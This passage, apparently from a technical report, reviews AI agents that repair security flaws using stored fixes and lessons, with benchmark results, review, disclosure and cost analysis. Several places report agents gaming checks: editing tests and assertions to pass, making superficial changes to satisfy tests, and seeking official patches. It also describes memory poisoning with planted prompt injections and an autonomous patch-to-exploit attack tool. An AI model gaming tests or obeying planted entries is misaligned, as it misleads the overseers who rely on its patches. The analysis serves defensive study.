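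| Failed attempt | `os.path.join(folder, name)`: `..` still works, and a name that starts with a slash now replaces the folder |
| Accepted fix | Resolve the full path, check it with `is_relative_to`, then open the file |
| Why it worked | The check runs on the real location, after `..` and symbolic links |
| Limits | Blocks legitimate links to other disks; doesn't stop an attacker who can swap files in the folder |
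| Evidence | Refuses `../../../etc/passwd`, `/etc/passwd` and `../invoices-old/7.pdf`; opens `2031.pdf`; opens 2019 invoices once the second disk is allowed |
| Status | Reviewed and released, with the date, the reviewer and who may read the entry |

The failed attempt is worth keeping because it looks like a fix and would pass some scanners. The evidence lets an engineer rerun the tests later instead of trusting the explanation, which a language model may have written.

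Suppose a scanner later reports a similar flaw in a program that lets suppliers download price lists. The knowledge base first selects entries with the same weakness type and language. It then ranks them by how closely their descriptions match the new one, usually with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. If $q$ and $e$ are the lists for the new flaw and a stored entry, a common measure of similarity is

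$$\mathrm{sim}(q,e) = \frac{q \cdot e}{\|q\|\,\|e\|}.$$

The agent still has to adapt the fix. If the price-list program runs on Python 3.8, `is_relative_to` doesn't exist. If the price lists are on a linked disk, the check will block them. The old tests didn't cover the new program, so the patch needs the same checks as any other. If it passes, the system can add the result to the entry. If someone later finds a way around the fix, the engineers have to correct the entry and recheck every program that reused it.

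### MemRepair's three memories

MemRepair, which Liu and colleagues published in May 2026, is the system that put a check at the copy in the GPAC example. It divides its knowledge base into three memories:

- 14,063 past fixes from CVEfixes, a public dataset, collected up to 2024
- repairs that MemRepair has completed itself, each with a short explanation of why the patch worked
- corrections, each with a patch that failed, the change that made it pass and a rule drawn from the difference

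The second and third memories grow as the system works. By the end of its run on SEC-bench, they held 116 and 86 entries, respectively.

Before writing a patch, MemRepair searches for entries from the same project with the same weakness type and language, because a project's own fixes follow its conventions. If it finds fewer than two, it adds entries from other projects. It searches the stored corrections only after a patch fails, looking for earlier failures that resemble the new one. It stops after three failed patches. When a patch passes, MemRepair stores the repair and any correction that led to it. It merges entries whose similarity exceeds 0.95 and periodically deletes those that no recent task has retrieved.

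On 200 SEC-bench tasks, MemRepair repaired 58.0%, while OpenHands repaired 38.5% with the same model and the same tool for checking patches. MemRepair cost an average of $0.26 per task, compared with $0.18 for OpenHands. MemRepair also repaired 58.2% of 225 vulnerabilities in PatchEval, a benchmark for Python, JavaScript and Go. Two rival agents scored under 38% there, but they used a different model, so the gap is weak evidence that the memories helped. On the C++ part of Multi-SWE-bench, a set of software issues from large projects, MemRepair solved 30.6%, while the specialised tool InfCode-C++ solved 25.6% with GPT-5. When both systems used DeepSeek-V3, the gap was smaller, with MemRepair solving 15.1% and InfCode-C++ solving 13.2%.

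Liu and colleagues also ran the SEC-bench tasks with one memory at a time.

| Memory in use | Repaired, of 200 |
|---|---|
| None | 72 |
| Past fixes from CVEfixes | 84 |
| MemRepair's own explained repairs | 96 |
| Corrections of failed patches | 101 |
| All three | 116 |

The largest memory, which held 14,063 past fixes, helped least, adding 12 repairs while the corrections added 29. A correction deals with a mistake much like the one the agent has just made, while a past fix shows what someone changed in other code. The benchmark may also have favoured the two memories that grew during the run. Its 200 tasks come from only 29 projects, or about seven tasks per project, so the agent had often just worked on related code (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2026, *Learning from Repair Experience*). A team whose projects rarely have vulnerabilities would probably gain less.

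#### Leaked answers and incomplete fixes

CVEfixes includes many of the vulnerabilities in the benchmarks, so the answers were in MemRepair's store. MemRepair excludes entries with the same CVE number as the task, as well as entries from the same project with later CVE numbers.

These filters can miss some leaks. One commit can fix several vulnerabilities, so the correct fix may also be stored under another CVE number. According to the method description, the date filter doesn't cover entries from other projects, although the paper's discussion of leakage suggests that it covers all entries. CVE numbers are only a rough guide to dates, because organisations reserve them in advance. However, leakage from CVEfixes can't explain most of the gain, because that memory contributed the least.

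A bigger concern is that MemRepair counts a patch as a success if it stops one PoC and passes the tests, a standard that greatly overstated agents' success on PatchBench. In ImageMagick, an image-processing program, MemRepair fixed a memory leak in the file that the PoC reached but missed similar leaks in another file. Its update rule stores incomplete repairs like this one in its memory as successes. Of the 116 successful SEC-bench patches, 30 left out at least one file that the developers had changed. Some of these block the attack in a different place or omit only a header file, but Liu and colleagues don't report how many are incomplete.

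### Storing lessons instead of patches

#### EvoRepair

Hu and colleagues built EvoRepair, which writes a lesson after every attempt, including failures. The lesson covers the cause of the flaw, the reasoning behind the repair, what happened during the attempt, rules for next time with a small example, and what remains unsolved. A language model then scores it for quality and for how well it would apply to other flaws. To choose lessons for a new task, EvoRepair takes the ten most similar ones, ranks them by

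$$s'(e) = \mu\,\mathrm{sim}(q,e) + (1-\mu)\,s(e),$$

where $s(e)$ is the lesson's score, and gives the agent the top five. With $\mu = 0.5$, for example, a lesson with a similarity of 0.8 and a score of 0.9 gets 0.85. It ranks above one with a similarity of 0.9 and a score of 0.4, which gets 0.65. If the agent writes a second lesson about the same vulnerability, the system keeps the one with the higher score, or merges them if the scores are equal.

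In one case, a JavaScript program built a shell command by joining `pdfinfo` to a file's path, so an attacker could add commands through a malicious path. Without stored lessons, the agent drifted towards superficial changes meant to satisfy the tests. When it had access to stored lessons, it found one from a similar flaw and replaced `exec`, which passes text to a shell, with `execFile`, which takes the program and its arguments separately.

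With GPT-5-mini, the lessons raised the number of repairs from 194 to 215 of 230 on PatchEval and from 155 to 174 of 200 on SEC-bench. These totals aren't comparable with scores from a single run, because the agent had up to 15 rounds to retry vulnerabilities it hadn't yet fixed, but the agent without lessons had the same number of rounds. To limit leakage, EvoRepair retrieves lessons about other vulnerabilities only if those vulnerabilities were disclosed before the current one.

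Hu and colleagues also compared lessons with raw patches in the first round, before the agent had any experience of its own. GPT-5-mini fixed 78 vulnerabilities without guidance, 57 when given developers' patches for similar flaws, and 105 when given lessons. But both versions of the coding model Devstral did slightly better with patches than with lessons, so the best format depends on the model.

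#### KeaRepair

Flaws with similar causes can need different fixes. Cao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Enhanced Agentic Vulnerability Repair*, give an example from audiofile, a sound library that read too many values into an array. An older tool retrieved a fix for another buffer overflow, which had capped the size at the buffer's capacity. The tool's patch for audiofile used a name that didn't exist, so it couldn't compile, and it left out a minimum value that the file format requires.

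Cao and colleagues' system, KeaRepair, summarises 5,480 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions as short descriptions of the root cause, the dangerous calls, how the flaw arises and the fixing strategy. It describes each pair twice, first following the data and then the conditions that control which code runs. For a new flaw, an agent uses static analysis to find the cause, then searches for entries with similar causes. The system ranks the results by how similar their code and the flaw's behaviour are to the new case. It worked best when code counted for only 30% of the ranking, perhaps because similar-looking code can lead a model to copy details that don't fit.

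With Gemini 3.1 Pro, KeaRepair fixed 46 of 55 vulnerabilities in C and C++, compared with 30 without retrieval. On 173 PatchEval vulnerabilities, it fixed 148 with Qwen3.5-Plus and 104 with Gemini. Each entry describes a single function, so entries offer little help with flaws that span several files. KeaRepair fixed none of the six flaws in the image program imageworsener, all of which needed coordinated changes across files.

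The 46 may include leaked answers. Cao and colleagues trained two competing tools on data without the test vulnerabilities, but don't report removing those vulnerabilities from KeaRepair's own store.

#### RAVEN

*RAVEN* (Gadey, Liu and Dmitrienko, 2026) stores ordinary patches but searches for them in four ways: by six keywords, by forty keywords, by the vulnerable code, and by a graph of that code's structure and data flow. Each search leads to one proposed patch, and a language model picks the best. Another agent searches the project's other files for relevant code. The system runs on a single workstation with open-weight models and takes about seven or eight minutes per vulnerability.

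RAVEN's success rate is 83.13% (133 of 160 vulnerabilities). At least 40 of the 133 fixes are "partial", meaning they stop the attack but damage the program's normal behaviour, so at most 93 vulnerabilities (58%) were fixed correctly. Even that figure is doubtful, because a language model judged the patches by comparing them with the real fixes, without running tests. The agent that reads the project also receives the real fix's commit message, which may describe the solution and wouldn't exist for a new vulnerability.

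| System | What it stores | Test | Repaired with stored knowledge | Repaired without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemRepair | Past fixes, explained repairs and corrections | SEC-bench, 200 flaws | 116 | 72 |
| EvoRepair | Scored lessons from successes and failures | SEC-bench, 200 flaws, up to 15 rounds | 174 | 155 |
| KeaRepair | Distilled causes and fixing strategies | 55 flaws in C and C++ | 46 | 30 |
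| RAVEN | Past patches, searchable in four ways | 160 flaws in Java and C | 133, at least 40 of them partial | Not tested |

### Whether stronger agents still benefit

Newer agents have beaten MemRepair's score without such a memory. In tests by Shen and colleagues, Codex solved all but about eight of SEC-bench's 300 tasks, so stored fixes could barely raise its score there. Memory might still make such an agent's fixes more correct, and PatchBench's stricter checks could show whether it does.

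There is evidence that memory can hurt performance on general coding tasks. *REM* (2026) gave the same stored experience to five models. The three weakest, which solved at most 31.3% of tasks without memory, gained 1.0 to 4.1 percentage points. The two strongest got worse with every form of memory, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 47.5% to 39.4%. Replacing the retrieved document with an ideal one didn't reverse the pattern, so poor retrieval wasn't the cause. *REM* suggests that the extra material displaced the reasoning of agents that would have found the fault anyway. Most of these results come from a single run per model, so the size of each change is uncertain.

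EvoRepair's results are more encouraging. With lessons, GPT-5-mini fixed 21 more vulnerabilities on PatchEval, even though it had fixed 84% without them. But GPT-5-mini is a small model, and Hu and colleagues did not test any of the strongest agents.

*What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) points out that simply trying again fixes many failures, so a fair test also has to check whether memory beats a plain retry. A team can run its agent on its own old vulnerabilities with and without the knowledge base, allowing the same number of attempts and the same spending. If the knowledge base doesn't improve the results, engineers can still search it for past fixes, but there is no reason to put those fixes in the agent's prompt.

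### Public sources of fixes

The CVE list and NVD are obvious starting points for a knowledge base, but they describe flaws much more reliably than fixes. In *Mapping NVD Records to Their Vulnerability-fixing Commits*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to trace 235,341 NVD records to the code changes that fixed them. NVD's references led to a fix for 8.7% of the records. Adding six other security databases and searches of GitHub raised this to 11.3%. About 86% of the changes they found were real fixes, so roughly one in seven would be a wrong example in the knowledge base.

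The low coverage is partly unavoidable, because many NVD records concern commercial products whose source code isn't public. *Can Highlighting Help GitHub Maintainers Track Security Fixes?* (2024) accounts for this by examining only CVEs with a patch link in GitHub's own database. NVD still lacked the link for 70% of them, although its coverage had improved in recent years.

The GitHub Advisory Database is smaller but better organised. Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) collected its 35,774 reviewed advisories in September 2026 for *Agents on the Patch Path*. GitHub had matched each advisory to the affected packages and versions. They could link 88% to a GitHub repository, but not necessarily to the fix itself. TensorFlow had 421 advisories, the second most of any project. Segal and colleagues also found signs of AI agents in the fixes or repositories behind 469 advisories. As that number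 grows, agents will increasingly learn from patches that other agents wrote, including patches with mistakes.

OSV combines advisories from many software ecosystems in a machine-readable format that can record the commits that introduced and fixed each flaw. CVEfixes also includes the code before and after each fix. Its first version had about 5,500 fixes, according to Nguyen and colleagues, who collected 37,441 of their own. Only 73% of the fixes they found by searching GitHub were correct, so a larger collection isn't necessarily more accurate. CORDIS lists a toolkit for mining code repositories among the results of the EU's Sec4AI4Sec project.

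Two collections deal specifically with AI. MITRE ATLAS catalogues techniques for attacking AI systems, with case studies and possible defences. AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, collects reports of model failures, including failures that involve no faulty code. Both can help engineers classify a problem, but neither is a library of tested patches.

#### Recording faults in weights

An entry about the shop's poisoned message filter could record that the engineers changed one weight from −1.2 to −0.39. Adding 0.81 to a weight in another filter would probably not help, even if that filter had the same fault, because its training would have produced different weights. The parts worth reusing are the specification, the messages that exposed the fault, the source of the poisoned examples and the repair method.

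The entry also needs the weights file's checksum, the numerical precision, the results on ordinary inputs and, if there is a proof, the region it covers and the verifier's version. If engineers fine-tune the filter later, its checksum will no longer match the entry, so they can tell that the old evidence no longer applies. Recording the source of the training data is especially useful because it lets engineers search for other models that learned from the same poisoned examples.

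### Wrong and outdated entries

Suppose a system stores every patch that passes its checks, and one in five is wrong, as with the best agent in Team Atlanta's comparison. Another agent then retrieves two of these patches. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is

$$1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36.$$

Engineers can reduce this risk by labelling each entry as plausible, reviewed or released, and letting agents use only reviewed fixes as examples. They should also run any new PoC for an old flaw against the stored fix.

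Deleting a wrong entry may not be enough, because the agent may already have acted on it or written new entries based on it. Wiping the whole memory also removes the good entries. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a method that traces and undoes the effects of a wrong entry. It recovered 85.3% of test cases, compared with 77.3% when a language model decided what to repair.

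A corrected memory entry may still be no more useful than having no entry. In *After the Fix* (2026), an agent succeeded on 22 tasks without stored experience, failed when it received a faulty entry, and succeeded again with the corrected entry. On those tasks, the correction only undid the harm the faulty entry had caused.

Entries can also go out of date. A knowledge base could reasonably have stored Langroid's list of permitted operations as a successful fix before someone found a way around it. MemRepair's clean-up rule wouldn't remove such an entry if agents kept retrieving it. A better rule is to record the versions that a fix applies to, check new advisories for the same component, and link the old entry to its replacement.

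Changing the language model can cause similar trouble. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) tested 48 stored histories after a switch between models. Rebuilding a searchable index for the new model worked every time, at a median cost of about one cent. Free-form notes were harder to rebuild from the original records. Notes rebuilt by a Qwen model reached at least 90% of the accuracy of memory made for the new model in 34 of the 48 histories, while those rebuilt by a Llama model never did. Teams should therefore keep the original patches and test logs as well as the lessons drawn from them.

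### Planted entries and private code

An attacker might submit a plausible fix to a public project, hoping that other people's agents will copy it. A planted fix for path traversal could skip comparing whole folder names, which would let `../invoices-old/7.pdf` through. The fix's description could also contain a prompt injection, such as an instruction to turn off a test.

*MemSecBench* (2026) planted malicious entries in the memories of 24 agent set-ups. On average, 50.3% of the attacks succeeded at every stage, from storing the entry to causing a harmful action. Where poisoning had succeeded, clean-up removed the planted entry in 86.3% of cases, but it did so without losing good entries in only 56.1%.

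The shop's engineers can make such attacks harder by recording where each entry came from, limiting who can add or change entries, and running the stored tests before accepting an entry. They should also keep dated copies of the whole store so they can restore a clean version. An agent that reads outside entries should have no passwords and should not be able to change its own tests or release a patch.

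If organisations share a knowledge base, a patch from the shop could reveal its folder names, business rules or passwords to a competitor whose agent retrieves it. If the shop hasn't installed the fix yet, an attacker could also use the entry to find the flaw. The safest arrangement is a separate store for each organisation, with the database enforcing who can read what. A prompt telling the agent not to reveal other customers' code wouldn't be enough. Where the models run also matters, since MemRepair sends descriptions to an outside embedding service, whereas RAVEN can run entirely on an organisation's own machine.

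Organisations can share what they have learned by publishing general rules instead of patches. KeaRepair replaces the names of functions, variables and types in its descriptions with general terms. This removes some private details, though an unusual business rule could still identify its owner. Removing too much detail makes the lessons less useful. When Hu and colleagues removed the worked examples from EvoRepair's lessons, repairs on PatchEval fell from 215 to 209 with GPT-5-mini and from 220 to 207 with Qwen3.5-Plus. For the invoice flaw, the shop could share a small invented program with the same mistake, along with the fix and its tests, and keep the real code private.

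## Reviewing, releasing and paying for automated fixes

A patch that passes every automatic check protects nobody until someone approves it, the developers release it and users install it. Language models have made patches easy to write, so most of the effort now goes into these last steps.

### Deciding which fixes a person must approve

In August 2026, researchers at the password manager company 1Password published a study called FLAWED, short for "Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects". *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) describes how they tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on six vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the Chrome browser, the mail server Exim, the messaging program ActiveMQ, the Java framework Spring AI and Google's coding agent Gemini CLI.

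For *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet wanted flaws too new to be in the models' training data. They also wanted hard ones, so they chose flaws whose official fixes touched several files, functions or code paths.

Each model worked in three ways: writing a single patch, revising a patch with the help of a validator, or exploring freely. Each vulnerability had nine prompts, which differed in tone, instructions and how accurately they described the flaw. With 20 attempts at each combination, each model wrote $3 \times 9 \times 20 = 540$ patches per vulnerability, and the two models wrote 6,480 across all the vulnerabilities. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which a model appeared to look for the official patch. The table shows the results for the other 6,080. The breakdown of the failures comes from TechRadar's *Shock horror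 — AI-generated security patches fall short*.

| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but changed the program's normal behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left at least one way to exploit the flaw | 49.3% |
| Fixed the flaw but added a new one | 2.3% |
| Left the flaw exploitable and added a new one | 2.2% |

The 26.0% is an average over prompts with right and wrong information. When the prompt contained only correct, carefully checked guidance, the share of clean fixes rose to 31%. When the guidance was wrong about the root cause or the direction of the fix, the share fell to 15%. Because wrong guidance lowered the share more than correct guidance raised it, it is worth confirming the root cause before asking a model for a patch. But even with correct guidance, more than two-thirds of the patches failed or changed the program's behaviour,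 so missing information wasn't the main obstacle.

More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were also fragile. In Spring AI, an attacker could get text to a component that evaluates expressions as code. Both models often escaped certain characters in the text, when the right fix was to switch to a restricted evaluator. Much like the blocklist for Langroid, escaping stops the known attack but leaves the dangerous operation in place. Hoodlet told eSecurityPlanet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* that about 17% remained after the team filtered out fragile patches. That is probably a share of all patches, since removing a third of 26% leaves about 17%.

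These results are a poor guide to how often models fix an ordinary bug, because the sample was only six vulnerabilities, all deliberately hard, and the success rate varied considerably between them. The large number of attempts makes the average precise only for those six. The two models also did most of the grading. Each patch got one grade from the model that wrote it and one from the other model, and people looked at disagreements, so a mistake that both models made could have gone unnoticed. After publication, 1Password acknowledged feedback that its default settings and cost limits may have held the models back. Newer models may also do better. The researchers work for a security vendor, which might gain from worry about insecure software, but 1Password has released all 6,480 patches so that others can check the grades.

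The researchers say that a patch no human has reviewed is a net negative. This seems right for patches merged unchanged from the model's output, but a team that compares outputs and replays variants of the exploit would discard many of the bad ones first. Anthropic advised 1Password to base verification on running the code and to keep experts as the final reviewers for now.

The shop could adopt rules like these. They are a judgement based on the error rates in earlier sections, and no experiment has tested them.

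| Change | Who approves it |
|---|---|
| Updating a library to a version that a published advisory lists as fixed | Nobody, if all tests pass |
| Replacing a direct call to `open` with `open_inside` | Nobody, if the attack fails and stored legitimate requests give the same results |
| Adding a new check or condition | One person who knows the code |
| Changing logins, permissions, refunds or stored data | Two people |
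| Changing a test, an assertion or these rules | A person who reviews that change separately from the patch |

A fix can merge automatically only if people have already decided what the right change is and the team can undo it quickly. Requiring a security advisory for library updates gives some protection against an attacker who takes over a library and publishes a malicious version. Automatic merging also needs a safeguard against agents editing tests and assertions to make their own work pass, as agents have done before.

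### Giving the reviewer evidence

Human reviewers catch some wrong patches, but the few experiments on this give little reason to rely on review alone. Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci (2024), in *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches*, asked 72 Master's students to review patches for seven vulnerabilities in Java programs. The patches came from older repair tools, and all had passed their tests. On average, the students recognised 43% of the wrong patches as wrong, judged about 11% to be correct, and were unsure about the rest or called them partly correct. They recognised 24% of the correct patches as correct.

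The students were then told that some patches came from a tool specialised in security, which was true for half of the students and false for the rest. Both groups shifted towards the labelled patches, whether or not those patches were correct. Among students given true labels, 17 switched from a correct patch to a wrong one. Most of the students had no experience of finding vulnerabilities, so professionals would probably do better, but a tool's reputation could sway them too.

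Reviewers can also have the opposite bias, against patches they believe a language model wrote. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026) analysed the choices of 79 students and 14 professionals. For each of four vulnerabilities, participants chose between two valid patches, both written by language models. The researchers then falsely told them that a person had written one of the two. Participants switched patches in 17% of cases when told that a model had written their choice, and in 6% when told that a person had. Professionals switched in 2 of 28 cases under each label, but that is too few cases to show that experience removes the bias.

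Switching did no harm in that experiment, because both patches worked. In practice, it is reasonable to be more suspicious of a model's patch if the model is wrong more often than the team's engineers. The participants' reasons are more worrying, because readability strongly influenced 86% of participants, and a model can write a clear, well-commented patch that is wrong. Professionals mentioned security in only 27% of their explanations, compared with 49% for students. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals took security for granted because they knew the patches had passed the tests.

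Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful or Harmful?*, plan to test whether people write better patches with a model's help. They have designed an experiment with 60 freelance developers and published a pilot with eight PhD students. Each student repaired two programs by hand and two with a small model, GPT-4o-mini. The researchers then used hidden tests to detect "fake fixes", which pass the visible functional tests but fail a security test.

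| | By hand | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 15.6 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Secure, working patches | 7 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Fake fixes | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The researchers had expected more fake fixes with the model, but the pilot is too small to be evidence against this. The pilot's most useful finding may be that students who didn't understand a flaw trusted the model's answer with little checking. Biolo and colleagues also cite an experiment by Serafini and others in which a rigged version of ChatGPT recommended MD5 for passwords, and developers relied on it too much despite warnings.

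These results suggest giving reviewers evidence they can check, ahead of the model's own explanation:

- the root cause, with the line where the program first goes wrong
- the result of the PoC and its variants before and after the patch
- every difference in output on legitimate inputs, with an example of each
- results from tests that a separate program ran on a clean copy
- any check that failed, or that nobody ran

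For the patch to `get_invoice`, the list of differences would show that the 2019 invoices no longer open. The team should also record which tool wrote the patch, but tell the reviewer only after they have decided. Projects on GitHub can now collect some of this evidence through a form that asks for a reproducible proof of concept, according to GitHub's *Structured forms for private vulnerability reports*.

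### Telling the maintainers

The shop can repair its own application without telling other developers, but the layer-name bug is in a library that other companies use. The shop's engineers should report it privately to the library's maintainers through the project's channel for security reports, and attach the PoC and the proposed patch. A repair agent should not have permission to open a public pull request (a proposed change that anyone can read), because that would reveal the flaw before a fix is available.

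Maintainers already receive more reports than they can easily handle. According to TechSpot (2026), Linux releases 6.9 to 6.19 each fixed about 500 vulnerabilities with CVE numbers. The number rose to about 1,000 with version 7.0, passed 1,500 in version 7.2 and is now approaching 2,000. A new version comes out roughly every nine or ten weeks, so 2,000 per release would be about 30 a day. Reports to the kernel's security team rose even faster, from two or three a week two years ago to five to ten a day.

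AI tools found most of the recent bugs, and most of the CVEs are low-priority or affect obsolete code, so the fourfold rise doesn't mean that Linux has become four times as dangerous. Deleting code that nobody uses is a complete repair and takes little work. The kernel's maintainers dealt with dozens of the CVEs by deleting old drivers and all the code for ISDN, an old digital telephone system.

Large projects get the most low-quality AI submissions, and their maintainers now rank burnout as their top concern, according to a Linux Foundation survey reported in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026).

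Patch the Planet, which OpenAI and Trail of Bits launched in June 2026, is an attempt to check findings before maintainers see them. Its engineers first ask the maintainers what help they want. The engineers then reproduce each finding, compare it with the project's documentation, remove duplicates, reassess severity and write patches. The maintainers decide which patches to accept and how to disclose the flaws.

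Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* gives results for the first week, which covered 19 projects, including Python, Go and the download tool cURL. The engineers opened 64 pull requests, and maintainers had merged 37 of them. They also filed 51 public issues, 19 of which were closed with a fix. These numbers exclude most private reports. In one private case, the maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, wrote and merged eight fixes of their own within hours of receiving the findings.

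The 37 merged requests don't measure how well the models repair vulnerabilities, because some of them add tests, security scanning or ordinary features. Expert review may also have missed some mistakes. Mierczuk and colleagues use two Patch the Planet patches as a case study of limitations that their own tool would have helped reveal. The method is also expensive, since Trail of Bits cleared the schedules of dozens of engineers.

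Other projects can copy parts of it. Trail of Bits found that even simple AI tools are good at spotting duplicate reports, especially when they compare the affected lines of code. False alarms and inflated severity are harder to filter, because models tend to rate everything as critical unless they have guidance. The best remedy was project-specific documentation that states what counts as a vulnerability and how serious each kind is. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft used similar filtering to reduce thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects.

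### Choosing when to publish

A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. They can compare the code before and after, work out what the new check prevents, and attack anyone who hasn't installed the update. A vague description of the change gives little protection against this.

Attackers have now automated the work of turning patches into exploits. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that Google's threat researchers found a system called exploit_agent on an attacker's exposed server. It continuously compares versions of popular web applications around each patch announcement. When it identifies a likely flaw, it drafts an attack and runs it without human involvement. The server also held stolen data. Two months earlier, Google had seen no fully autonomous attack system in use against real targets.

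Attacks can follow disclosure very quickly. When two flaws in PaperCut's print-management software became public in August 2026, attackers were already exploiting them. Security researchers then used language models to build working exploits within a day. Four days after disclosure, attackers began a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations and probably also relied on language models.

Suppose that half of the remaining users install an update each week. The share still vulnerable after $d$ days is

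$$0.5^{d/7},$$

which is 91% after one day and 67% after four. If automatic updates reached half of the remaining users each day instead, these figures would be 50% and 6%. Faster installation may therefore protect more people than a few extra days of secrecy.

Developers sometimes make the problem worse by publishing a fix in stages. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses "backport gaps", in which a fix is on a project's public main branch but missing from a released version. Attackers and defenders can now easily find these gaps, which used to be very hard to find. Maintainers should prepare fixes for every supported version in private and publish them together.

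Secrecy can also fail before the fix is ready. Researchers and manufacturers had agreed to disclose Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in the design of computer processors, on 9 January 2018. But Linux developers had to make some changes in public, and outsiders worked out from these that something serious was wrong. The companies disclosed the flaws on 3 January instead, before some of the updates were ready.

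Waiting is also risky, because someone else may find the same flaw. OpenAI reported a vulnerability in Firefox that Mozilla patched two days before the hacking contest Pwn2Own. Five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox then withdrew, probably because several had been relying on that flaw. Researchers commonly give developers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, but that may be too long for a serious flaw that a widely available model can find. The shop's engineers should agree with the library's maintainers on a publication date and on what to do if the news leaks or attacks begin. The engineers can prepare a temporary defence, such as refusing uploaded model files until the fix is installed.

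### Preparing to undo a fix

A wrong patch may break something that only real customers' requests would reveal, so the shop should first install it on a few of its servers. If the patch breaks one legitimate request in 1,000, those servers must handle about 3,000 requests for a 95% chance of showing the problem. When attackers are already using the flaw, the shop can't wait that long and should accept more risk of disruption.

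Reverting to the old version also brings back the vulnerability, which may be public by then. The engineers therefore need a temporary defence they can switch on before reverting. For instance, if the new `get_invoice` fails, they could turn off invoice downloads and email invoices until they have fixed it.

Some fixes change stored data in ways that the old program can't read. After customers' password hashes move from MD5 to bcrypt, for example, restoring the old login code would lock those customers out. Engineers should test the old version on a copy of the new data before release. For a repaired model, they should keep the previous weights file with its checksum and settings, though restoring it also restores the fault.

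### The cost of a correct fix

In the FLAWED study, an attempt cost an average of $2.11 with ChatGPT 5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8, or $2.46 across the two. This covers writing and validating a patch, but not the work of confirming that it is right. A more useful figure is

$$\text{cost per correct fix} = \frac{\text{model usage} + \text{review}}{\text{number of correct fixes}}.$$

The example below assumes one attempt at each of 100 hard vulnerabilities.

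| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Model usage | 100 × $2.46 = $246 | FLAWED |
| Correct patches | 26 | FLAWED |
| Wrong patches that automatic checks discard | 40 of 74 | Assumption |
| Correct patches that automatic checks discard | None | Assumption |
| Review of the other 60 patches | 60 × 2 hours × $100 = $12,000 | Assumption |
| **Total** | **$12,246** | |
| **Cost per correct fix** | **$471** | |

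A correct fix costs about 190 times as much as a generated patch, and review accounts for 98% of that cost. Halving the price of the model would save only $5 per correct fix. If better automatic checks discarded 60 of the wrong patches instead of 40, the cost per correct fix would fall to $317. OpenAI hasn't published the cost of review or the number of correct patches for its search of the Linux kernel, so the same calculation isn't possible there.

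The example also assumes that reviewers catch every wrong patch. In Papotti and colleagues' experiment, students accepted 11% of the wrong patches. If reviewers accepted the same share of the 34 wrong patches that reach them in the example, about one in eight released fixes would be wrong.

The 74 vulnerabilities without a correct patch still need one. If an engineer's fix costs $1,000, including review, repairing all 100 by hand would cost $100,000. Trying the model first and repairing the rest by hand would cost $86,246, a saving of 14%. The saving would be about 43% if the model fixed 59% of the flaws, as the best agent on PatchBench did, and the automatic checks discarded the same proportion of wrong patches. For flaws as hard as those in FLAWED, using the model saves some money, but engineers still have to do most of the work.

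The person who runs the model doesn't always pay for the review. Someone who sent all 100 patches to volunteer maintainers without checking them would spend $246 and give the maintainers 200 hours of work, worth $20,000 at the assumed rate. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that many of those maintainers have no reliable funding. Whoever generates the patches should therefore pay for the first review and send maintainers only the patches that pass.
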